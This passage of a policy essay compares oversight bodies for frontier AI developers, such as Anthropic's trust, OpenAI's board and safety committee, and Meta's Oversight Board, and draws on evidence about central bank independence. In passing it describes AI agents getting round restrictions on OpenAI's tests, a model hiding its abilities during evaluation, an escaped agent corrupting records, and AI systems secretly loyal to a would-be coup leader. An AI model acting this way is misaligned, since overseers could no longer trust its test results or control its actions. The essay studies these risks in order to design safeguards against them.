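The founders may also be able to override the trust altogether if the staff support them, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi's commentary on the prospectus. Class E shares, which carry votes on a few special matters, go to employees almost entirely in proportion to the ordinary shares they have pledged to charity. Employees who have given their shares away have less reason to care about the price. The founders have a larger financial interest. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* lists more than 240 million shares for each of them, including some options, which would be worth about $20 billion at the offer price of $83. They have promised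 to give away 80% of their wealth, but even the remainder is a strong reason to want the company to do well.

In the founders' defence, they created the trust voluntarily, and their special Class F share protects the company from investors who want faster releases. Anthropic has also planned for the share to disappear once most of the founders have left. The directors would then move to staggered three-year terms, which would slow down a hostile buyer. The Standard adds that the directors would have to respect the company's public purpose even if someone who did not care about it acquired the Class T share. thezvi expects the trust to run Anthropic after the founders' departure, but thinks it looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than for AI safety.

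The listing made one kind of enforcement easier. Under Delaware law, shareholders can sue a public benefit corporation's directors for failing to balance the required interests only if they own at least 2% of its shares or, in a listed company, shares worth at least $2 million, if that is less. Before the listing, 2% of Anthropic would have cost about $30 billion at the offer price. Now about 24,000 shares are enough. But a standard much like the business judgment rule will usually protect the directors. The directors also owe no duty under Delaware law to outsiders merely because those outsiders have an interest in the public purpose. If an escaped Claude agent corrupted a hospital's records, the hospital could sue for the damage, but not for the directors' failure to consider hospitals.

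On the day of the listing, Dario Amodei promised to take as long as necessary to make sure Anthropic's systems were safe. "We will not bend to either business or political pressure," he said, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. An investor who lost money because the promise was knowingly false might have a claim, although courts tend to find that no reasonable investor relies on statements this general. Someone who feared the next model would have no claim. Stavros Gadinis, a Berkeley law professor quoted by Head Topics, thinks the trust can hold Anthropic to account on safety only up to a point.

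### Five days at OpenAI

In November 2023, OpenAI's board faced one of the hardest tests of any oversight body inside an AI company. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit, and from 2019 the nonprofit controlled a business that could take investors' money. The investors had no vote on the nonprofit's directors, and OpenAI warned them in its documents to think of their investment "in the spirit of a donation". The nonprofit had six directors, including the chief executive, Sam Altman, and a majority could dismiss him without giving a reason.

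1. On Friday 17 November, four directors dismissed Altman and announced that he had not been "consistently candid" with the board. They also removed Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, as its chair, and he resigned the same day. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, heard the news shortly before the public did.
2. Over the weekend, investors and executives pressed the directors to bring Altman back. The directors refused, and on Sunday night they appointed Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming company Twitch, as interim chief executive.
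3. A few hours later, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new research team at Microsoft.
4. On Monday, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to join them unless the directors resigned. One of the signatories was Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, who had voted to dismiss Altman three days earlier.
5. Late on Tuesday, the directors agreed to reinstate Altman. Three of the four who had dismissed him left the board, and the fourth, Adam D'Angelo, stayed on with two new directors. Altman and Brockman did not immediately get their own seats back.

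No court overturned Altman's dismissal, and neither Microsoft nor the staff had any legal power to do so. The directors could have stayed on the board and kept Shear as interim chief executive, but they might have controlled a company with almost no employees. The staff's threat to leave for Microsoft was believable because Microsoft had the computers and a licence to much of OpenAI's technology. The employees also had money at stake, since many were about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion.

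This episode is strong evidence that a board's legal power over a laboratory is worth little if most of the staff would rather leave than obey. It is weaker evidence of what would happen if a board stopped a dangerous training run. The law firm WilmerHale investigated for OpenAI's new board, which published a summary in March 2024. According to that summary, the old directors had acted within their broad discretion, and they acted because trust in Altman had broken down, not because they were worried about product safety. They had also given the staff almost no explanation. A board that published alarming test results might keep many of the researchers on its side, although the people who most wanted to continue the run would probably dispute the results.

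Anthropic's trust could face the same difficulty. If its directors dismissed Dario Amodei over a safety dispute, he would still be one of the founders who together hold 50.1% of the general vote, and competitors would be eager to hire his staff. The trust would be in a weaker legal position than OpenAI's old board, which never needed a founder's consent.

### OpenAI's Foundation and its safety committee

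In October 2025, OpenAI's business became a public benefit corporation, and its nonprofit took the name OpenAI Foundation. Only the Foundation can appoint the corporation's directors, and it can remove them at any time. It also received about 26% of the corporation's shares, then worth around $130 billion, while Microsoft held about 27%. This stake gives the Foundation a financial reason to want successful releases, whereas Anthropic's trustees get nothing from their special share.

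Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, leads the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee. The committee can require the corporation to reduce a risk and can even stop a release. Of these bodies, it comes closest to having the Authority's power. But like the standards body Hassabis proposed, it has power over releases but not training runs. To stop a run, the Foundation might have to go through the corporation's directors, much as Anthropic's trustees would. The committee also works in private. When the Associated Press asked Kolter in November 2025 whether it had ever stopped a release, he declined to say.

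OpenAI needed the attorneys general of Delaware and California to accept the reorganisation, because they supervise charities in their states. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, issued a statement that she did not object, which set conditions, and California's, Rob Bonta, signed a memorandum with the company. The main terms were:

- On safety and security, the corporation's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission and must ignore shareholders' profits.
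- The safety committee stays with the Foundation, and its chair may attend the corporation's board meetings but may not be one of its directors.
- Within a year, at least two of the Foundation's directors, including Kolter, must have no seat on the corporation's board.
- OpenAI must tell Delaware's attorney general in advance about significant changes to its governance.

The third term matters because, when the reorganisation took effect, everyone on the Foundation's board except Kolter was also a director of the corporation, including Altman. If the Foundation had wanted to dismiss the corporation's directors for ignoring a danger, most of its board would have been voting on their own dismissal. Two outsiders among eight or so directors would improve the discussion but would be outvoted if the others voted together. The Foundation has no shareholders, and its directors choose their own successors,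 so nobody else can vote them out.

The attorneys general can take OpenAI to court if it breaks its commitments, whereas Anthropic has no outside official with that power. However, the next attorney general may not want to sue, and a duty to give notice of a change is much weaker than a duty to get consent.

Private individuals have had less success. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and gave it tens of millions of dollars, sued it, alleging that it had betrayed its charitable purpose. In May 2026 a federal jury in California found that he had sued too late, and the judge accepted the finding, so the court did not decide whether OpenAI had betrayed that purpose.

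Reuters reported in October 2025 that OpenAI was preparing for a stock market listing that might value it at up to $1 trillion. A listing would not in itself affect the Foundation's right to appoint directors. But Anthropic's founders got their special share while the company was preparing to list, when lawyers were already rewriting its constitution, so Jennings and her successors would have good reason to read OpenAI's drafts closely.

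### Meta's Oversight Board

Facebook, now Meta, announced in 2018 that it would let an independent body review some of its decisions about what people may post. The Oversight Board began taking cases in 2020. It shows how a company can fund an oversight body without controlling its annual budget. Meta put $130 million into an irrevocable trust in 2019 and in 2022 promised another $150 million. The trust owns a separate company, which employs the board's staff and pays its members.

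The trustees formally appoint the board's members, but the members largely choose their own colleagues. The trustees can remove a member for breaking the board's code of conduct, but not for a decision that Meta dislikes. Changing the board's charter requires the agreement of Meta, the trustees and a majority of the board. An advocate of the Authority could copy most of this design, especially the advance funding, because a body that already holds several years' income can survive a short dispute with its funder. That money eventually runs out, however, as the second payment shows.

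The members' rulings bind Meta only on particular pieces of content and accounts. For example, Meta has promised to restore a photograph if the board says it should go back up, unless doing so would break the law. On wider policy, the board can only make recommendations, which Meta must answer in public but can refuse.

The Oversight Board was seriously tested in its best-known case, which concerned Facebook's indefinite suspension of Donald Trump after the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021. In May the board upheld the suspension but ruled that it could not be open-ended, and gave Facebook six months to choose a proper penalty. Facebook complied and set a term of two years. By contrast, in January 2025 Meta ended its fact-checking programme in the United States and loosened its rules on hateful speech without first consulting the board. The board could only object, and in April it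 said that Meta had acted hastily.

The Oversight Board has obvious limits as an overseer of frontier AI. It could order Meta to take down a faked video, but not to stop training the model that made it. To give the board that job, Meta would have to write a new charter and find different members, since the present ones are mostly experts in law, journalism and human rights.

### Evaluators on the inside

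In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators the kind of access that its employees have. Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. thezvi interprets the prospectus to mean that Anthropic will go ahead with the evaluators by itself but will slow down only if the whole industry does.

This access would make it harder for developers to choose what outsiders see. An evaluator who can read internal messages and watch a training run does not have to wait for the finished model. In May 2026, such an evaluator might have asked about the strange traffic on OpenAI's network, or might have misunderstood it, as the company's engineers did.

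An embedded evaluator would still be in a far weaker position than an official inspector. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps its own inspectors permanently at every working nuclear power station. It pays them, a federal statute gives them access, and the commission can order the owner to shut down the reactor. An embedded evaluator has access only because the developer agreed to it, and she has no power to stop a run. She can report her findings to the managers and, if her contract allows, to the public. A useful contract would let her report a grave danger to a named official without asking the developer, and would require the developer to explain publicly why if it ended her access.

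If a developer broke its promise, the evaluators' employer could sue only if it had a contract with the developer, and would probably win money rather than access. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive their customers, which might include a company that advertised its embedded evaluators while keeping them out of its offices. A company that openly announced it had changed its mind would be harder to pursue.

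### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord on what it calls super intelligence. Each company is to keep internal controls, make a board committee responsible for them, and bring in an outside auditor. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but no court will enforce it. He also said he would name someone to oversee it, but the accord contains no penalties for that person to impose.

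The committee is probably the more useful part, because it makes certain directors responsible for asking about danger. If they ignored the answers, a shareholder could later name them in a lawsuit. Anthropic already has a safety and risk committee, made up of Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Narasimhan got his seat through the trust, and loops infers that Liddell did too. At a company without a trust or a foundation, the committee would consist of directors elected by shareholders, and the full board could usually replace them or dissolve the committee.

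The companies can mostly decide the details that determine the auditor's position. The law requires a listed company to have its accounts audited and a committee of independent directors to choose the auditor, and the PCAOB inspects the auditor's work. No such law exists for AI safety, so the auditor has the same reason as a licensed verifier to please its client. The committees could weaken that incentive by appointing auditors for a fixed term, such as five years, and publishing the reasons if one left early.

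### How good are these bodies?

| | What can it stop? | Who chooses its members? | Who can change its terms? | Who outside the company can enforce them? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's trust | Nothing directly, but it elects most directors | The trustees | The founders and employees together, on thezvi's reading | Some shareholders |
| OpenAI's safety committee | A release | The Foundation's directors | The Foundation's directors, within the undertakings | The attorneys general of Delaware and California |
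| Meta's Oversight Board | Meta's decision about a post or account | The board's members and trustees | Meta, the trustees and the board together | Probably nobody on behalf of users |
| Embedded evaluators | Nothing | The developer and the evaluators' employer | The same two parties | Their employer if it has a contract, and regulators in cases of deception |
| Accord committee and auditor | Whatever the company's board allows | The company's board | The company | Nobody |

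The best argument for company bodies is that they can act now. They have better access than a public agency, and they can be quick. A board can meet by video within hours, as OpenAI's did to dismiss Altman. Company bodies also avoid the constitutional problems of a federal commission, because a trustee who votes for a new director is using a shareholder's rights, not the president's power. A company also doesn't need statutory grounds to stop its own work, so it can halt a training run because two engineers are uneasy about it.

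People outside the company who are at risk usually cannot enforce its internal rules. This would matter less if the oversight bodies' powers were secure, since a careful trustee might protect outsiders who had no right to her help. But people who gain when the company grows have the power to change most of these bodies. This is a problem even if they aren't greedy, because in a race with other laboratories, honest founders can easily persuade themselves that the world is safest if their own company stays ahead.

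OpenAI's undertakings suggest a partial remedy. A company could bar anyone from weakening its oversight body without the consent of a public official, such as a state attorney general, and sign an agreement that lets the official enforce this in court. Anthropic could do this for the Long-Term Benefit Trust without new legislation if an attorney general agreed to take on the job. The founders would give up some freedom to repair a trust that had gone wrong, and shareholders might object. The official might also lack the staff to understand the changes she was asked to approve.

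## Whether independence on paper holds in practice

In November 2023 OpenAI's directors had the legal power to dismiss their chief executive, but they could not make the dismissal last. Premise 5 of the argument for the Authority is that legal limits hold under this kind of pressure. AI oversight bodies are too few and too young to test that premise. Central banks provide better evidence because most countries have one, their charters are public, and politicians who want cheap credit before an election have an obvious motive to interfere.

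*Independence in practice* is the extent to which a body makes its decisions free of outside pressure, whatever its charter says. Economists have compared it with legal independence for more than thirty years.

### Scoring charters and counting governors

*Measuring the Independence of Central Banks and Its Effect on Policy Outcomes* (Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti, 1992) scored the central bank laws of up to 72 countries from the 1950s to the 1980s. Each law received a score between 0 and 1 on each of 16 criteria, which covered the governor's appointment and dismissal, control over policy, the bank's objectives, and limits on its lending to the government. For dismissal, a law scored 0 if it let ministers dismiss the governor at will and 0.83 if it allowed dismissal only for reasons unrelated to policy.

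The same method can be used to score the independence of the Authority's chair. Suppose she has a six-year term (0.75), a minister appoints her (0), nobody may dismiss her over policy (0.83), and she may hold no other government post (1). Her average is about 0.65. If a court then strikes out her protection from dismissal, her average falls to 0.44. But these four points make up only a fifth of the total score, so the Authority's overall score would drop by just 0.04, even though the change could decide every difficult case.

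Cukierman and colleagues had another reason to distrust the written law. Argentina's law gave the central bank governor a four-year term, but by tradition he offered to resign whenever the government or even the finance minister changed, and governors lasted about a year on average. The researchers therefore also counted how often each country replaced its governor. A government that often replaces its governor can keep looking until it finds a compliant one, and a governor who expects to leave soon has little reason to plan beyond the next election. Low turnover is weaker evidence of independence, because an obedient governor may stay for decades. Iceland changed its governor once in 29 years and had the highest inflation of the rich countries in the sample.

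The typical score for central banks' legal independence was almost identical in rich and poor countries, but the laws seemed to matter only in the rich ones. Cukierman and colleagues measured inflation as the share of its value that money loses in a year, which is half when prices double. Among rich countries in the 1980s, they estimated that going from the lowest legal score to the highest was associated with a loss about 3 percentage points smaller each year. In poor countries, the legal score made no visible difference, but replacing the governor every two years instead of every five was associated with an extra loss of about 8 percentage points a year.

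In the rich countries, the law's effect came from its limits on lending to the government. The rules on appointing and dismissing the governor made no significant contribution, which matters to advocates of the Authority because those rules resemble the protections it needs. They may have mattered less because informal pressure on a governor leaves no record, unlike a forbidden loan, which shows up in the accounts.

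It is also hard to tell cause from effect. High inflation damages a governor's reputation and makes him easier to sack. In this data, turnover in one decade predicted inflation in the next, and inflation in one decade also predicted turnover in the next. A country whose voters hate inflation may have both a strong central bank law and stable prices, without the law causing the stability.

Later work has made the results look weaker. *Inflation in Developing Countries* (2001) used a larger sample that included the 1990s, and found that turnover often stopped mattering after controlling for other influences. Where it still mattered, the result depended on countries with very high inflation. *An Analysis of Monetary Policy Evidence and Theory through Meta-Analyses* (2025) describes a study that pooled 294 estimates of the effect of independence on inflation. Overall, the estimates pointed in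 the expected direction, but outside the formerly communist economies the study could not confirm any real effect, possibly because researchers had not published their unsuccessful results.

### Who gets the job

Since 2016, reforms have increased central banks' legal independence in 35 cases and reduced it in 7, according to a count cited by IMFS (2026), a research institute in Frankfurt. But politicians may have turned to other ways of influencing central banks, such as choosing who runs them. Ioannidou, Lambert and colleagues (2025), in *(In)dependent Central Banks*, studied 317 appointments of governors in 57 countries between 1985 and 2020. They used biographies, press coverage and survey responses from 262 academic economists to judge how independent each new governor looked. The biographies could show, for example, whether a governor was a friend or former colleague of the people making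 the appointment.

Stronger central bank laws did not lead to more independent governors. Where a central bank had gained the right to set monetary policy by itself, laws meant to shield the governor from politics were associated with more political appointments. Ioannidou and colleagues describe this as a seesaw, in which a government that loses one means of control relies more on another. The Supreme Court's June ruling for a Federal Reserve governor leaves political appointments possible, because the president still nominates her successor.

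A one-standard-deviation increase in a governor's independence was associated with inflation 0.46 percentage points lower and a 4.1-point smaller chance of a government debt crisis. Ioannidou and colleagues warn that governments already in financial trouble may be more likely to appoint political allies. The economists surveyed also knew how each governor's term had turned out, which may have influenced their answers. The first concern applies less to investors' reactions. Government bonds gained about 0.12% in the 11 days around the announcement of a more independent governor, a small change but in the expected direction.

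Bolhuis, Mano and Thorell (2026), in *The Macroeconomic Consequences of Undermining Central Bank Independence*, studied 132 changes of governor in 28 economies since 2000. They read news reports and classed a change as political if, for example, the government had forced the old governor out. In economies where most changes were political, people expected long-run inflation to exceed the official target by about one percentage point. They found no such pattern for legal independence scores. Economic growth rose for a while after a political change, which helps to explain why governments are tempted to make one.

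The damage also depended on who replaced the governor. Long-run inflation expectations rose by about a percentage point when a political appointee held unorthodox views, such as a willingness to coordinate with the finance ministry, but not when the appointee was orthodox. Bolhuis and colleagues compared each country with similar ones that had kept politics out, but no comparison can remove every difference between governments that sack their governors and those that do not.

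Some governments weaken the laws that protect a central bank's independence instead of dismissing its governor. SUERF's *Populism and central bank independence*, which covers about 60 countries, is subtitled "legal erosion without governor dismissals".

### Other regulators

The political scientist Fabrizio Gilardi adapted the central bank scores to regulators of telephones, electricity, food and other industries in Western Europe. He found that governments gave regulators more formal independence where they needed to reassure investors or feared that their successors would undo their policies. Because governments do not grant formal independence at random, it is harder to compare regulators that have more of it with those that have less.

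In 2007 Martino Maggetti compared the law with actual behaviour at 16 European agencies. He found that formal independence was neither necessary nor sufficient for independence in practice. Other factors also mattered, including an agency's age and its membership of networks of European regulators.

Legal protection can make agencies more independent on average even if it is neither necessary nor sufficient for independence in practice. Chris Hanretty and Christel Koop made a similar argument in *Shall the Law Set Them Free?* (2013). Using statistics on the replacement of agency heads, they found that agencies with stronger legal protection tended to be more independent in practice. Laurenz Ennser-Jedenastik later found evidence pointing the other way. He examined over 700 senior appointments at more than 100 agencies in 16 countries, and found that people with ties to a governing party were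 more likely to get the job where the agency had more formal independence.

These findings are compatible. A protected agency head keeps her job longer, so a government has more reason to choose a friend. None of these researchers had a measure of results as good as inflation, so they learned mostly who held the post and for how long, and much less about what those people decided. Still, the evidence is enough to show that protecting the Authority's members from dismissal without also controlling their appointment would only partly secure their independence. The charter could require that two bodies, elected by different people, agree on each member.

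### Capture with the charter intact

*Capture* happens when a regulator comes to serve a politician or the industry it regulates instead of the public. It rarely requires a change in the law.

A government that dislikes all the candidates can leave seats empty. The US Federal Election Commission needs four of its six members to make most major decisions. It had fewer than four for most of the period from September 2019 to December 2020, so it could not open investigations, although its statute had not changed.

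**Budgets.** Cukierman and colleagues asked experts in 23 countries who actually set the central bank's budget, because a bank that has to ask for money can be made to wait. The US agency that supervised the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac depended on Congress for its annual funds. In 2006 it reported that Fannie Mae's lobbyists had tried to add a clause to a spending bill that would have cut the agency's funding until its director was gone. The agency was not a neutral source, but the clause it described would have used its budget to force out the director without changing its legal powers.

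A regulator usually learns about a product from the company that makes it. In 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived American aviation officials about flight-control software on the 737 MAX. The officials had the authority to demand more pilot training but did not know that they needed to use it, and they left the software out of a key report on training. Two of the aircraft crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people.

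The threat to independence that people mention most is later employment by the companies being overseen, and the evidence on it is mixed. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found in 2018 that American patent examiners granted more patents to the firms that later hired them. But Ed deHaan and colleagues found in 2015 that SEC lawyers who went on to defend companies had generally been tougher enforcers, perhaps because toughness advertised their skill. An AI inspector who hopes to join a developer might be lenient to please it, or might be strict to show that they are good at the job. Banning such moves would prevent the leniency, but it would also put off some of the few people able to do the work.

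### Why AI inspectors would need discretion

A rulebook limits regulatory capture because anyone can see when an official breaks a rule, but rulebooks are poorly suited to frontier AI. In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, Wills instead argues for *supervision*, which combines wide powers to gather information with staff discretion over how to respond. The law would forbid companies from training models above a certain size unless they submitted to supervision. Staff could then read internal documents, sit in on meetings, and respond with anything from informal advice to revoking a licence.

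His reason is that nobody yet knows which rules would be right. A rule about testing before release, for example, does not address the danger a model poses while its developer is still using it privately. The abstract of his longer paper, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, adds that governments should use supervision only where no other kind of regulation would work and the goal is worth the risk of giving officials so much discretion. Frontier AI seems to meet this condition, though that depends on how serious one thinks the dangers are.

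The Authority would need this discretion too. Under its charter, members are to ask whether safeguards are inadequate, but somebody has to choose which safeguards to examine and which odd results to pass on. The essay *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies* compares the task with bank supervision. In 2014 the Federal Reserve had teams of 15 to 20 people for each of the eight largest American bank groups. They could not read everything, so they relied on material that the banks had selected and summarised, sometimes for the banks' own purposes. Because only a handful of companies are at the frontier, a government could afford similar teams for AI, but those teams would also have to rely on material that the companies had selected and summarised.

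Discretion also makes capture hard to see. An inspector who decides not to pursue a strange test result has broken no rule, and confidentiality keeps her decision from the public. She may be honest but, after two years among clever and friendly engineers, find their explanations convincing. The essay calls this cultural capture, as distinct from material capture, which works through pay and jobs.

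Wills proposes to move supervisors between companies at least every five years, make them wait several years before joining a company they supervised, have them study one question at several companies at once, and appoint someone to argue against the prevailing view. These are reasonable precautions, but rotation means that inspectors have to leave just after learning how a developer's systems work. Five years is also a very long time in AI. Comparing companies may be the best of these precautions, because it shows inspectors what a good answer looks like before anyone persuades them to accept a bad one.

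### Officials who can refuse

Human staff, described so far as a weakness, are also one of the oldest checks on power. In October 1973 President Nixon ordered his attorney general, Elliot Richardson, to dismiss the special prosecutor investigating him. Richardson refused and resigned, and his deputy also refused. The third official in line dismissed the prosecutor, but the refusals showed the whole country that something was wrong, and Nixon left office the following August.

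Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), argue that AI could remove this check. Their reasoning runs roughly as follows.

1. Someone who wants to seize or abuse power has always needed many others to cooperate, including soldiers and civil servants.
2. Those people sometimes refuse, and the fear that they will restrains leaders.
3. Advanced AI systems could do much of their work.
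4. A leader could have systems that obey him alone, or that are secretly loyal to him.
5. So a leader with such systems could act without the consent he used to need.

To illustrate step 5, suppose an unlawful plan needs 100 officials, and each has a 5% chance of refusing or telling a journalist. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one does so is over 99%. If 100 copies of one AI system do the work instead, they will tend to respond alike, so the chance that any of them refuses may be close to 5%. Real officials influence one another, so the true difference is smaller, though probably still large.

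Replacing the Authority's inspectors with AI systems would create a modest but real danger that the chair could misuse the systems. Suppose she wants to halt a run at a company because its chief executive insulted her, and she asks for a report that exaggerates what the model can do. A human inspector might refuse or warn the other members. An obedient system would write the report, and the members would vote for a halt in good faith.

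The third step is the weakest for now, because a leader who wants to arrest a judge still needs people to do it. Step 2 also relies on selected historical cases. Many more officials have followed orders than have refused them as Richardson did, and nobody has measured how often the fear of refusal prevents an abuse. The argument identifies a danger that designers should take seriously, but it does not show how likely a coup is.

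AI staff who could read every message and test log at a developer would also narrow the information gap that makes inspectors dependent on the developer, and they would not be seeking a later job there. However, the most capable inspector might well be a model built by one of the regulated developers. The Authority would then have to make sure, for example, that OpenAI's model was as strict with OpenAI as with Anthropic.

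### Systems that follow the law

Davidson and colleagues propose, among other safeguards, that AI systems in government should follow the law and refuse to help with a coup. Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues develop this idea in *Law-Following AI* (2025). They want developers to design AI agents that refuse unlawful orders, even from the people they work for, and they think this matters most for agents that do government work. In the Authority's case, the system would refuse to falsify the report because doing so is illegal.

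An AI system that refuses unlawful orders could improve on human officials, who get tired, frightened or ambitious. The main difficulty is that the law is often unclear. A system that accepts the opinion of a president and his lawyers on whether an order is lawful will refuse almost nothing. One that relies on its own reading of the law may mistakenly block an elected government in every office at once. A sensible compromise is for the system to refuse only clear violations and send doubtful orders to a court or to an official outside the chain of command.

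The power to change the system's training should also belong to people who do not give it orders, and they should keep a public record of each change. If the chair can quickly have the system retrained after it refuses an order, the refusal offers little protection. Even with this separation, developers would need to provide evidence that the training makes the system respect limits, because the agents in the 2026 incident got round the restrictions on OpenAI's own tests.

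### Lessons from administrative law

Legislatures already delegate work to agencies that know more than they do and may pursue their own aims. *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (Caputo, 2025) argues that the rules for controlling such agencies offer lessons for delegating to AI systems. In the United States, Congress must give an agency an "intelligible principle" to guide its decisions, and must very clearly authorize it to settle a question of major importance. The agency often has to consult the people affected, and it must give its real reasons. This lets a judge who cannot tell whether a chemical is safe at least check whether the agency looked at the evidence.

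Caputo applies this to setting the level of risk at which a developer must test a model thoroughly. An AI system following clear instructions could do the research and suggest a level, which an accountable human would accept or reject. Some decisions, such as setting the most critical risk limits, might stay with humans or under close human direction.

The Authority could use this division of labour. An AI system might search a million test records and recommend a halt, but the members would still vote and sign, and they would need enough time and knowledge to disagree. If they have approved the last 200 recommendations without changing a word, their signatures are no longer evidence that anyone has made a judgement.

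The comparison with human officials is most doubtful when it comes to giving reasons. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues gave language models example questions in which the right answer was always option A. The models became more likely to choose A, but their explanations did not mention the pattern. Human officials also invent reasons after the fact. Caputo suggests that, with further research, tools for examining a model's internal workings might eventually reveal more about its motives than anyone can learn about an official's. But an official who lies about her reasons can lose her job or go to prison, and no one has worked out an equivalent for software. Caputo calls his analysis preliminary, and it is best read as a list of safeguards to try.

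### When checks fail together

A body with several checks on it can usually survive the failure of one. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, gives the example of a central bank that explains itself badly. Legislators can still question its governor, and if they dislike her answers they can replace her when her term ends. He argues that these checks are separate only because the overseers understand roughly what the bank does. Without that understanding, they could not follow its published reasons, judge the governor's answers or know when to replace her, so all three checks would fail together.

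Rost's main case is a superintelligent AI system that holds public authority. No such system exists, but he says the pattern applies wherever AI systems advance faster than the tools for understanding them, and it fits the Authority closely. Suppose a model has learned to hide its abilities during tests. The inspectors report that it is harmless, the members vote to let the run continue, a court finds their reasons adequate, and the legislature praises their restraint. Four institutions have checked the decision, but all relied on the same misleading test.

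One might object that Rost guarantees his conclusion by imagining a system that nobody can understand and then judging it by theories that require understanding. He replies that the same standards give varied results for existing institutions, so they don't predetermine the outcome. This only partly answers the objection, because people understood the institutions that produced those results. He has no data on how quickly checks weaken as understanding declines, which is what a designer would most like to know.

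Overseers can also judge some things without understanding how they work. A person who cannot follow a chess program's reasoning can still see that it has won. The Authority's members can count escape attempts, check whether a model reached the open internet, and watch the computers stop after a halt order. They could also commission tests from teams that use different methods and do not see each other's results, so a single trick is less likely to fool them all. The charter could also put the burden of proof on the developer by treating any seal that nobody can explain or test as inadequate. This rule would halt some harmless runs, and it would work only as long as the members could tell a sound demonstration from a merely persuasive one.
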